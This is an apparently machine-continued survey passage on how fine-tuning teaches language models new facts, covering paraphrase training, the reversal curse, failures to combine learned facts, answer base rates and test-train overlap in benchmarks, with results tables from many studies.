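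They tried adding two kinds of training data. With ten rewordings of each question, the model still learned 99% of the new facts in the largest set, but slightly more old facts moved down. With ten HighlyKnown facts for each new one, the share of facts that moved down fell to 14.9%, but the model learned only 48% of the new facts. For 100 or 500 new facts, adding ten of either kind per fact did not reduce the damage. Adding ten of either kind also lowered MMLU scores.

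*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* concludes instead that LoRA teaches a model only how to begin a response and which style to use. The two findings are compatible if repetition and the choice of layers matter. Pletenev and colleagues repeated short facts ten times and trained the feed-forward layers. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) trained LoRA additions of equal size on Wikipedia text and found that a small Llama model retained more facts with the additions in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers. Kaplan and colleagues had found the same difference without LoRA.

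### How many restatements a new fact needs

All these experiments count a fact as learned when the model can answer the question it was trained on, or one much like it. A few passes through the data are often enough for that. Getting the model to answer differently framed questions about the fact takes more than that, and several groups have shown that training on many different statements of the fact can work.

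In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' pretraining data ended. They continued pretraining on Wikipedia passages about the events, using either one copy of each passage or ten paraphrases written by GPT-4. They compared this with retrieval, which finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

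| Model | Base model | One copy | Ten paraphrases | Retrieval, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 |

Training on one copy of each passage improved two models' scores slightly and made Llama 2's much worse. Training on ten paraphrases of each passage raised all three models' scores by 4 to 11 points over the base model, while retrieval raised them by 23 to 42 points.

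*Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) describes a method that extracts separate facts from a text and turns them into instruction data. On a dataset about companies, a Llama model's accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases per fact and began to level off at around three. A few paraphrases may be enough when each fact is already isolated and is tested fairly directly.

Teaching a model the contents of long documents takes far more training text. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 265 stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, so that it could answer 4,609 questions without seeing the text. The stories total about 1.75 million tokens, and language models generated up to 700 million tokens of training text from them, about 400 times the original. Four existing ways of generating this text gave smaller and smaller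 gains as the amount of text grew, and none caught up with retrieval.

A mixture of generated questions and rewritten documents worked better. At 700 million tokens, the model reached 67.0%, compared with about 65.3% for retrieval. Focusing each rewritten document on a particular question increased the relative advantage over retrieval from 2.6% to 4.4%. Across two models and three benchmarks, this method beat retrieval in five of six cases. Training can therefore teach new facts well enough to compete with looking them up, which counts against any claim that fine-tuning cannot do so.

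Part of the gain still came from practice at recall. When Han and colleagues replaced the questions about the stories with questions about unrelated medical records, the model did better than with rewritten stories alone, though not as well as with questions about the stories. Training on answers without a short explanation gave poor results, and most small question-answer datasets consist of such answers.

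Each doubling of the training text raised accuracy by about the same number of points. From curves fitted to four Qwen3 models, Han and colleagues estimated that a 14-billion-parameter model would need 102 times the original text to match retrieval, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model 813 times. They trained these models on at most 88 million tokens, about 50 times the original, so both estimates extrapolate well beyond the data. Even the lower estimate amounts to roughly 670,000 tokens per story, whereas 3,000 question-answer pairs at 30 tokens each total only 90,000 tokens.

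## What a learned fact changes in the answers to other questions

A fact learned in fine-tuning raises a model's score on unseen items only if it helps the model answer questions other than the one it was learned from. Suppose a training set includes a question about the capital of Toledo District, with the answer "Punta Gorda". The table lists five questions that a benchmark might contain, ordered from most to least closely related to the training question.

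| Relation to the training fact | Test question | Does the training example contain what is needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Same fact, reworded | Which town is the seat of Toledo District's government? | Yes |
| Converse | Of which district is Punta Gorda the capital? | Yes |
| Consequence | On which sea does the capital of Toledo District lie? | Yes, if the model knows where Punta Gorda is |
| Same subject | How many people live in Toledo District? | No |
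| Independent fact | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | No |

A fine-tuned model may still get a question wrong when the last column is "yes". Models handle rewordings of a learned fact fairly well, but they often fail on its converse and its consequences.

### The same fact in other words

*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sell for their own models. Customers upload question-answer pairs and can use the tuned model, but can't see its weights or the details of the training. The training data were questions about news from September 2024, which the models could not have seen in pretraining, and 150 questions about 25 invented people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the three OpenAI models.

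| Test questions | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, as in training | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| News, reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 |
| Invented people, as in training | 100 | 99 | 91 |
| Invented people, reworded | 89 | 35 | 19 |

GPT-4o mini had clearly learned the facts in a form it could use. GPT-4o had memorised nearly as many answers but often failed to give them when the wording changed. After training, it correctly gave the temperature at the start of a baseball game as 103 degrees, but answered 93 when the question was reworded. For the news questions, the researchers also changed the general instructions and the layout of the prompt, which may explain part of the drop. Google's two Gemini models learned at most 6% of the new facts, even when tested with the original wording, and mostly kept replying that they knew of no such person. That may reflect how Google's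 service trained the models more than what they could learn.

Updates to existing facts transferred less well. When the researchers renamed functions in a software library, the OpenAI models memorised 94–100% of the new names but used them correctly in only 6–18% of short programming tasks. A model has to suppress the old name as well as learn the new one.

The form of the training examples also matters. Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence*, took 126 facts about events of 2024 and wrote each one in four formats: a question with its answer, a sentence with a blank, a French sentence to translate into English, and a text to convert into JSON (a structured data format). They fine-tuned five models on each format separately. For each fact, they then asked one reworded question and one broader question that a model could answer only by applying the fact. The table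 gives averages over the five models.

| Training format | Reworded questions | Broader questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 53% | 24% |
| Fill in the blank | 34% | 15% |
| Text to JSON | 20% | 16% |
| Translation | 16% | 12% |

Before training, most of the models scored between 5% and 10%, so 126 question-answer pairs taught them many new facts. Larger models learned more. After training on the question-answer pairs, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 answered 38% of the reworded questions correctly, and a 72-billion-parameter version answered 72%.

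Jan and colleagues attribute the differences between formats to how deeply a task makes the model engage with the content. A simpler explanation is that in translation and conversion to JSON, the prompt already contains the fact, so the model can produce the right output by rewriting the prompt, without needing to store the fact. A question or a blank leaves the answer out, so the model must get it from its weights. Training on questions also resembles the test more closely, which probably adds to the advantage.

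### From a document to a question

A model may also be trained on a document that states a fact and later be asked a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this with 100,000 invented people. They gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, drawing nearly all of these attributes independently at random. They pretrained small models from scratch on biographies of everyone, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on the same kinds of question about the other half.

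The fine-tuning questions contained no information about the people in the test, so any accuracy above chance had to come from the biographies. How often the model could retrieve those facts depended on how the biographies were written.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
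| Five with different wording, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five with different wording, in random orders | 96.6% |

When trained on a single biography per person, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but answer few questions about it. Even a model with 682 million parameters that had seen each biography 1,350 times had close to zero accuracy on questions about most attributes.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each person's attributes from the model's activations. When the model had seen one biography per person, a classifier using the activations just after the name predicted the employer no better than chance. It succeeded only with the activations at the word right before the employer. The model had apparently linked the employer to the combination of birth date, city and university that came before it, which a question containing only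 the name doesn't provide. The model correctly answered 33% of the questions about the birth date, which always came right after the name. After five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could predict all six attributes almost perfectly from the name alone.

Mixing the questions about half the people into pretraining also worked. The model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, even with only one biography per person. It first learned the answers to the questions and then used them to make sense of the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who studies to pass the test. These results required 300,000 questions, six for each of 50,000 people.

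*Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tried a similar approach with real documents and far fewer questions. The researchers trained Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about 256 films from 2023 and asked it questions about those films. They also had articles on 1,720 other films, with about five questions per film, roughly 8,500 in all. The table gives exact-match accuracy on the test films.

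| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Articles on the test films | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| Articles on all films, then questions on the other films | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Questions and articles on the other films, then articles on the test films | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| None, with the article in the prompt | 72.2 | 78.2 |

The order of training made a large difference. Jiang and colleagues call the successful order pre-instruction-tuning, and suggest that a model stores the facts in a new document more usefully if it has already learned how people ask for facts. The benefit carried over to other subjects. The 7B model trained in this order on questions and articles about subjects other than film scored 36.9% on the test films, compared with 23.6% for the usual order.

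To isolate the effect of question practice, Jiang and colleagues also trained the 7B model on the articles about the test films and then on thousands of questions about other films, without the articles on those films. Its accuracy was 27.1%, compared with 27.6% without the questions. The document training already included 64 question-answer pairs to keep the model from forgetting the format, and the questions about other films did not improve its recall of facts about the test films.

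### The converse of a learned fact

If a film had only one director, "Daphne Barrington directed it" and "the director is Daphne Barrington" state the same fact. Models often learn such a fact only in the order they were trained on. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. The name came before the description in 30 of the facts and after it in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, to show the model that such statements are reversible. The table gives exact-match accuracy for the largest model (175 billion parameters).

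| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When prompted with a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. The result was the same with larger models, other training settings and a dataset of 40,000 examples.

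One possible reason is that the training loss in the first section rewards a high probability of the answer given the question, $P(a \mid q)$, and has no term for the probability of the question's subject given the answer. Training on "The capital of Toledo District is Punta Gorda" changes what the model predicts after "Toledo District", but the loss does not require a change in what it predicts after "Punta Gorda". Consistent with this, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model pretrained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. Changing the fine-tuning method then raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

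In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept the usual loss but changed the data. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, leaving names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

Pretrained facts seem to show the same asymmetry. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and got a correct answer 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the celebrity, it was correct 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son when given her name. This comparison is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appears in GPT-4's training data.

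### What follows from learned facts

Some questions require a model to combine a learned fact with another one. *FineTuneBench* tested models that had memorised the weights of invented people on whether a person weighed more than 150 pounds and which of two people was heavier. After training, accuracy on the questions about one person rose from 38% to 45% for GPT-4o mini and from 57% to 61% for GPT-4o, but fell from 63% to 54% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On comparisons, the three models scored between 29% and 39%, about the same as before training. The comparisons are mostly yes-or-no questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would probably have scored higher.

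More recent work found the same gap in a more controlled experiment. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught facts from medical and academic databases to six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models recalled at most 6% of these facts before training and 97–100% afterwards. Dai and colleagues then asked them two kinds of question that combine facts.

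- A chaining question leads through an entity that it doesn't name. One training fact gave IGFBP3 as a gene expressed in the embryo, and another gave mecasermin as a drug that targets IGFBP3. The test question asked which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo.
- An intersection question asks what two subjects have in common. Training gave ALB as a carrier for the drug acitretin and also for propiolactone, and the test question asked for the carrier of both.

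The models correctly answered 77–98% of the intersection questions but only 5–18% of the chaining questions. The high scores on intersection questions are weak evidence of reasoning, because their answers are the same as the training answers. A model that has linked ALB to either drug can repeat it. The gap on chaining questions remained in larger models. Having the model write out its reasoning helped, raising Qwen2.5 7B's score from 12% to 39%.

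To test whether the model already had the missing information, Dai and colleagues copied the activations for the name in the question from one layer to another and let the model continue. This adds no new information, but the share of chaining questions answered correctly rose to 18–54%. They used the correct answers to choose the most effective layers, so this is an upper limit. Copying activations from an unrelated fact also raised the Qwen models' scores somewhat, from 8–12% to 15–19%. Still, much of the failure seems to come from where the model stores a fact. Early and late layers held the facts, but the middle layers, which appear to combine facts, didn't receive them.

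Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't correct this, because once a model gives the right answer to every training question, the loss is close to zero and the weights hardly change. Dai and colleagues therefore added a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert h_{\text{mid}} - h_{\text{late}} \rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{late}} \rVert^2}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual loss on the training answers. $h_{\text{mid}}$ and $h_{\text{late}}$ are the activations for the subject's name halfway and three quarters of the way through the network, and $\lambda$ is the term's weight. Training pulls the middle activations toward the late ones, which it treats as fixed. With $\lambda = 1$, accuracy on chaining questions almost doubled for two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth for two Llama models, and the models recalled the training facts as accurately as before.

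### The same facts in the prompt

These failures don't come from a general inability to reverse or combine statements. In the experiments on the reversal curse, models could deduce the converse when the original statement was in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) systematically compared fine-tuning on facts with putting them in the prompt in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same set of invented facts in each way, then asked the same questions.

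On the invented celebrities from the reversal experiments, the prompted model answered nearly all the converse questions correctly. The fine-tuned model got almost none right, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names offered. Fine-tuning had taught it which names tend to be answers, so it consistently chose names that had appeared as answers in training, and the correct name never had.

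Lampinen and colleagues also tested syllogisms about nonsense words. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" imply that all troff are yomp. The fine-tuned model scored somewhat above chance, possibly because word associations are enough for some forms of syllogism, but the prompted model did much better.

The gap was smaller when the facts formed a connected system. The test used a real hierarchy of 110 animals and objects, with nonsense words substituted for the real ones, described in 2,200 short documents. The fine-tuned model then did better than chance on converses. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have been trained on "eagles have wings", which gives it another way to associate eagles with birds. Prompting still worked better overall, though neither method did well on categories with only one fact in the documents.

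As a remedy, Lampinen and colleagues put the training documents in a model's prompt, had it write out converses and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then matched or beat prompting on many tests. The added text states the converse or consequence directly, so the test question is again a rewording of something in training. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, but *The Future of Facts* (2026) lists both the reversal curse and the advantage of prompting among the established findings on how models learn facts.

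*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, January 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about 2024 events, written to require more than one fact. The models scored 28–33% without help, 65–75% with retrieved passages in the prompt, and 81–88% after fine-tuning on questions and answers.

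However, the training and test questions came from the same passages. For each 200-token passage, one language model wrote two training questions and another wrote two test questions. A passage that short contains only a few facts, so many test questions probably covered a fact that the training questions had already given. The fine-tuned models had also practiced choosing among options written in this way. Fine-tuning produced a similar jump, from 34–46% to 78–87%, on general science questions that required no knowledge of recent events. Good recall of reworded facts and practice at the test could explain the result, so it doesn't show that the models combined newly learned facts.

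### Other questions about the same subject

Knowing one fact about a subject usually doesn't help much in predicting its other attributes. In the invented biographies, knowing a person's university doesn't help predict their birthday. Real attributes are often correlated, though, so a model can answer some questions correctly without having learned the facts being tested. If 80 of the 100 people in a test died in the country where they were born, a model that had learned only their countries of birth could score 80% on their countries of death by giving the country of birth as the answer.

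A fine-tuned model may also give the trained answer to a question that merely resembles the training question. Wu and colleagues replaced 2024 with a future year in their news questions, so that the correct response was to decline to answer. The OpenAI models declined only 4–10% of the time. When the question about the temperature at the baseball stadium referred to 2030, the answer was still 103 degrees. The models had linked the answer to the general form of the question, largely regardless of the date.

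### Why independent facts can't help

For independent facts, a limit applies to every possible learner. Let $K$ be everything that pretraining gave the model, $D$ the fine-tuning data and $A$ the unknown answer to a test question. If the training facts carry no information about the answer beyond what pretraining gave, then for every possible answer $a$:

$$P(A = a \mid K, D) = P(A = a \mid K)$$

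The best that any learner can do is to give the most probable answer, so its highest possible expected accuracy on the question is:

$$\max_a P(A = a \mid K, D) = \max_a P(A = a \mid K)$$

This limit doesn't depend on the training data $D$. A larger model, more epochs or a better training method can't raise it, because none of them adds information about $A$.

Suppose a model is trained on the birthdays of 500 people and then asked for the birthdays of 100 others who appear nowhere in its training data. If all 365 days are equally likely, each answer has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The expected number of correct answers is $100/365$, or about 0.27, the same as before training. The chance of at least one correct answer is 24%, but the chance of three or more is less than 0.3%. If the model got ten right, the likely explanations would be that some of these people appeared in its pretraining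 data or that their birthdays were in the training set.

The limit applies to the best guess that pretraining makes possible, and a model may do worse than that before fine-tuning. Independent facts can therefore seem to help. Fine-tuning on questions about half of the people in the invented biographies raised accuracy on the other half because the answers were already in the weights. Deeb and Roger found little or no gain in a control experiment with invented birth years that were not in the weights.

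Models still answer questions about facts they haven't learned. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, an open model, was asked for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so a model that always answers will nearly always be wrong about birthdays that were missing from its training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contrasts arbitrary facts such as birthdays with systematic ones such as arithmetic. Practice on some additions can help with others because the same rule applies to all of them.

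### Base rates of answers

Even when the facts in a training set and a test are unrelated, their answers can follow a similar distribution, which a model can learn. Suppose a training set has questions about which country each of 500 small villages is in, and the answer is Poland for 30% of them. On a test of 100 other villages from the same source, a model that always answers "Poland" will score about 30%, though it hasn't learned where any village is.

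The independence argument is still valid, but its condition is no longer met, because the model can learn from the 500 answers which countries are common in this dataset, and this helps it guess each test answer. If the model usually guessed France before training, and 5% of the villages are there, learning to guess the most common country instead would raise its score from 5% to 30%. For birthdays the effect is tiny, because no date is much more common than the others.

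The scoring method also affects the gain. Suppose the other 70% of the villages are spread evenly over 70 countries. A model that has learned these proportions and always gives its most probable answer scores 30%. If it samples its answers in the same proportions, the expected score is:

$$0.30^2 + 70 \times 0.01^2 = 0.097$$

That is less than 10%, from the same knowledge of the dataset.

Fine-tuned models fall back on base rates in this way. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) varied the answers to the training questions that were unfamiliar to a model. The correct options for these questions were spread evenly over the letters in one version and split equally between B and C in another. As the test questions became less familiar, each model's answers moved toward the proportions in its own unfamiliar training examples. This tendency probably explains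 part of the small gain on never-produced facts in the 60-question experiments of Ye and colleagues.

Always guessing the same answer can work fairly often, even in data designed to prevent guessing. For the invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li report that a constant guess gets the first token of the university right 37% of the time, presumably because so many names begin with "University". For the city where a person works, the figure is 15%, since many of the companies have their headquarters in New York.

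A fair baseline for each type of question is therefore the score from always giving the most common training answer. If a test includes both birthplaces and countries, a single baseline would be too low for the countries and too high for the birthplaces. Using training answers that are wrong for every test question, as Ghosal and colleagues did, also removes the problem.

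## Test questions that are already in the training data, exactly or reworded

Learning one fact can't help a model with an independent one, but training and test sets that look separate often share some facts. Test-train overlap means that test questions or answers also appear in the training data, either word for word or reworded. Researchers call this overlap "contamination" if it lets a model score higher without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

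### Three degrees of overlap

*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) distinguishes between exact copies of test questions, rewordings with the same meaning, and other questions from the same source as the test. For example, TriviaQA's test set includes the question "What is measured by a Hygrometer?". The first row of the table is hypothetical, but the other two questions are in TriviaQA's training set.

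| Degree of overlap | Training question | Does it supply the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | What is measured by a Hygrometer? | Yes |
| Rewording, or semantic duplicate | What does a hygrometer measure? | Yes |
| Another question from the same source | What is force 11 on the Beaufort scale? | No |

The third degree is contamination only in a loose sense, because it includes the ordinary practice of splitting a benchmark at random into training and test questions. The next section covers the gains that come from it.

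Chai and colleagues compared exact copies with rewordings by fine-tuning several models on general instruction data mixed with some questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They then tested each model on those questions and on rewordings that were not in the training data. They also trained a comparison model on the same number of examples, none of them from MMLU. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 3 8B answered correctly.

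| Times each question appeared in training | Same questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| 1 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| 3 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

A single appearance in the training data raised accuracy by about 16 points on both the original and the reworded questions. In *FineTuneBench*, by contrast, GPT-4o often failed on reworded questions about facts it had memorised. The multiple-choice format may explain part of the difference, since a model only has to recognise the right option.

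### Repeated questions in three standard datasets

Test questions can overlap with training data even when nobody has leaked the test. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three datasets that researchers used to measure factual knowledge. Natural Questions and WebQuestions contain questions people typed into search engines, and TriviaQA comes from quiz websites. All three had been divided at random into training and test questions, and no test question was an exact copy of a training question.

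Lewis and colleagues used a program to find test questions with at least one listed answer that matched a listed answer in the training set, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation. Finding repeated questions required human judgement, so they took 1,000 test questions from each dataset and, for each question, showed annotators up to 50 training questions with similar answers. The annotators marked whether any of these had the same meaning and answer as the test question. Two people checked a sample of 100 questions and agreed 93% of the time.

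| Dataset | Training questions | Test answers that recur in training | Test questions that recur in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79,168 | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | 78,785 | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| WebQuestions | 3,778 | 57.9% | 27.5% |

WebQuestions shows that a training set of a few thousand questions can already cover more than a quarter of a test.

A repeated answer alone is weak evidence of overlap, because "David Bowie" can be the answer to many unrelated questions. TriviaQA also lists about 14 acceptable answers per question, which makes chance matches more likely. Repeated questions are stronger evidence. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Another 14 required some ability to recognise a paraphrase, and 5 required more understanding. The annotators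 sometimes matched questions too loosely, as when they paired one about when the Mets last won the World Series with one about when they won the pennant, which is a different title. But both questions had the same listed answer, so a model that had memorised one would still be marked correct on the other.

Lewis and colleagues then broke down the scores of two closed-book models. One was Roberts and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter T5, with extra pretraining on filling in missing names and dates. The other was BART, a much smaller model that Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned themselves. For comparison, they wrote a program that finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. The table gives exact-match accuracy.

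| System | Dataset | All questions | Question recurs in training | Only the answer recurs | Neither recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Natural Questions | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| T5 | WebQuestions | 44.7 | 82.1 | 44.5 | 22.0 |
| BART | Natural Questions | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| BART | TriviaQA | 26.7 | 67.3 | 16.3 | 0.8 |
| BART | WebQuestions | 27.4 | 71.5 | 20.7 | 1.6 |
| Most similar question | Natural Questions | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
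| Most similar question | TriviaQA | 28.9 | 81.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Most similar question | WebQuestions | 26.4 | 78.8 | 17.1 | 0.0 |

BART almost never gave a correct answer that was missing from its training set. On two of the three datasets, it did slightly worse than a program that can only repeat training answers.

These results weakened an earlier claim. Roberts and colleagues had used T5's scores to estimate how much knowledge pretraining had stored in its weights. But if 32.5% of the Natural Questions test recurs in training and T5 gets 77.2% of those questions right, they contribute

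$$0.325 \times 77.2 \approx 25$$

of its 36.6 points. About two thirds of T5's correct answers were therefore to questions whose answers it had also seen in fine-tuning. For WebQuestions, the share is about half.

T5 may already have stored many of those answers, so the remaining points don't measure its stored knowledge either. Questions without overlap also seem harder. Common answers such as countries tend to recur, which leaves the rarer answers in the last column. Even the best system with access to Wikipedia answered only 34.5% of these questions in Natural Questions, compared with 51.4% of all questions. T5 did much better on them than BART, which suggests it had stored some of the facts in pretraining. But T5 was also trained on the development questions, which Lewis and colleagues did not check for overlap, and this could explain part of its lead. They left out T5's TriviaQA results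 because Roberts and colleagues had divided that dataset differently, so the score of 50.1 in the first section has no such breakdown.

### Training on reworded test questions

The rewordings in those datasets arose by accident. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reworded test questions deliberately, to see how high a score this could produce. They had a strong language model such as GPT-4 reword every question in a test set, fine-tuned Llama 2 or CodeLlama on the reworded questions, and then gave the fine-tuned model the original test. The test sets included HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and MMLU. For MMLU, they also reworded the answer options and trained for 16 passes through the data.

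| Model | Benchmark | Before | After training on rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 |

The 13-billion-parameter models reached the level of GPT-4, then the strongest model, which scored 67.0 on HumanEval. Learning the format can't explain much of the improvement on MMLU and GSM8K, because the original models were tested with five solved examples in the prompt and the fine-tuned models with none. Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU also raised the larger Llama model's score on the English test, to 80.9%.

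Developers commonly check for contamination by string matching, which means searching for identical sequences of words or characters in the training and test data. GPT-3's developers searched for 13-word sequences, and GPT-4's searched for 50-character sequences. One GSM8K problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" and asks what she earns by selling the eggs she doesn't use. A reworded version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day" and has the same numbers and solution. The two versions never share more than four words in a row, so a search for 13-word sequences would not match them.

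Yang and colleagues tested a search for matching ten-word sequences on three MMLU subjects. Its F1 score was between 0.82 and 1 for exact copies and 0 for every set of rewordings. The zero is partly due to their method, because they had replaced any rewording that such a search could detect. The search might detect less careful paraphrases, which can leave longer sequences intact. Still, the scores show that a dataset can pass this check while containing the answers to an entire test.

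### Overlap in instruction datasets

Yang and colleagues also searched public training data for reworded test questions. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar training item and asked GPT-4 whether the two were the same. A later section discusses how far such detectors can be trusted. The table lists some of the fine-tuning datasets.

| Training data | Examples | Benchmark | Test items with a reworded copy |
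|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAlpaca | 20,000 | HumanEval | 21 of 164 (12.8%) |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | 78,300 | HumanEval | 13 of 164 (7.9%) |
| MathInstruct | 262,000 | MATH | 769 of 5,000 (15.4%) |
| MATH training set | 7,500 | MATH | 79 of 5,000 (1.6%) |
| FLAN, reasoning subset | 184,000 | MMLU | 76 of 14,042 (0.5%) |
| WizardLM Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | MMLU | 75 of 14,042 (0.5%) |

An OpenAI model wrote the examples in CodeAlpaca, so the overlap with HumanEval could have arisen without anyone copying it. One of the matches is an exercise to write a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n, which is so common that two sources could easily include it independently. Factual questions can coincide in the same way. For example, MMLU and FLAN both include a question about which meat is in a Reuben sandwich.

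Memorising these copies can directly raise a benchmark score by at most the percentage of its questions that have copies in the training data. If 0.5% of MMLU's questions have a reworded copy, memorising all of them adds at most half a point. Memorising the copies in CodeAlpaca could add up to 12.8 points on HumanEval.

*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (Ichinose, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found even greater overlap between real conversations and tests of general helpfulness. The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats between people and chatbots. Developers often reuse its instructions for fine-tuning. The paper compared these instructions with three benchmarks in which a judge model rates free-form responses. Its percentages are the shares of benchmark prompts that have a match among the LMSYS instructions. The share of LMSYS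 instructions that match a benchmark prompt must be far smaller.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Exact match in LMSYS-Chat-1M | Match by character sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 | 26 (32.5%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | 191 (23.7%) | 314 (39.0%) |
| WildBench | 1,024 | 2 (0.2%) | 21 (2.1%) |

Some well-known test prompts may be in the training data because users pasted them into a chatbot to try it out. Unlike the questions in a trivia dataset, these prompts have no official answer to memorise. A model that trains on them is trained on the same requests it will be tested on, paired with another model's responses.

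Ichinose and colleagues tested whether this practice explained their own results. They had built their training data with CoDIT, a method in which a tuned model writes the responses but favours words that its base model would be less likely to choose. The aim was to teach instruction following without also trying to pass on the tuned model's knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B scored much higher after training on this data than after training on other public datasets. Because the instructions came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, they removed every instruction that closely matched a prompt in any of the three benchmarks and trained again on 80,000 of the remaining examples. The AlpacaEval figures are the percentage of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo that the model won.

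| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0, original data | AlpacaEval 2.0, filtered data | WildBench, original data | WildBench, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDIT, responses from Gemma 3 27B | 72.9 | 69.6 | 54.1 | 52.1 |
| CoDIT, responses from Qwen3 8B | 55.3 | 53.5 | 48.3 | 46.8 |
| WebR-Pro, a public dataset | 34.5 | 35.9 | 37.2 | 39.4 |

The CoDIT models lost between one and four points and kept most of their lead. Even that loss may be unrelated to overlap, because the original CoDIT datasets had 250,333 examples, three times as many. Copies of AlpacaEval prompts therefore explain little of the advantage, although they covered nearly a quarter of the test. The evidence is weaker for MT-Bench, which had the most overlap, because Ichinose and colleagues did not retest it. Their filter also relied on shared character sequences, so it would have missed thorough rewordings like those of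 Yang and colleagues.

### Benchmarks memorised in pretraining and brought out later

A fine-tuning dataset that contains no test questions may still raise a score through contamination. If the base model memorised the test in pretraining, a little further training may be enough to get it to produce the answers, by the same process that elicits any other stored fact.

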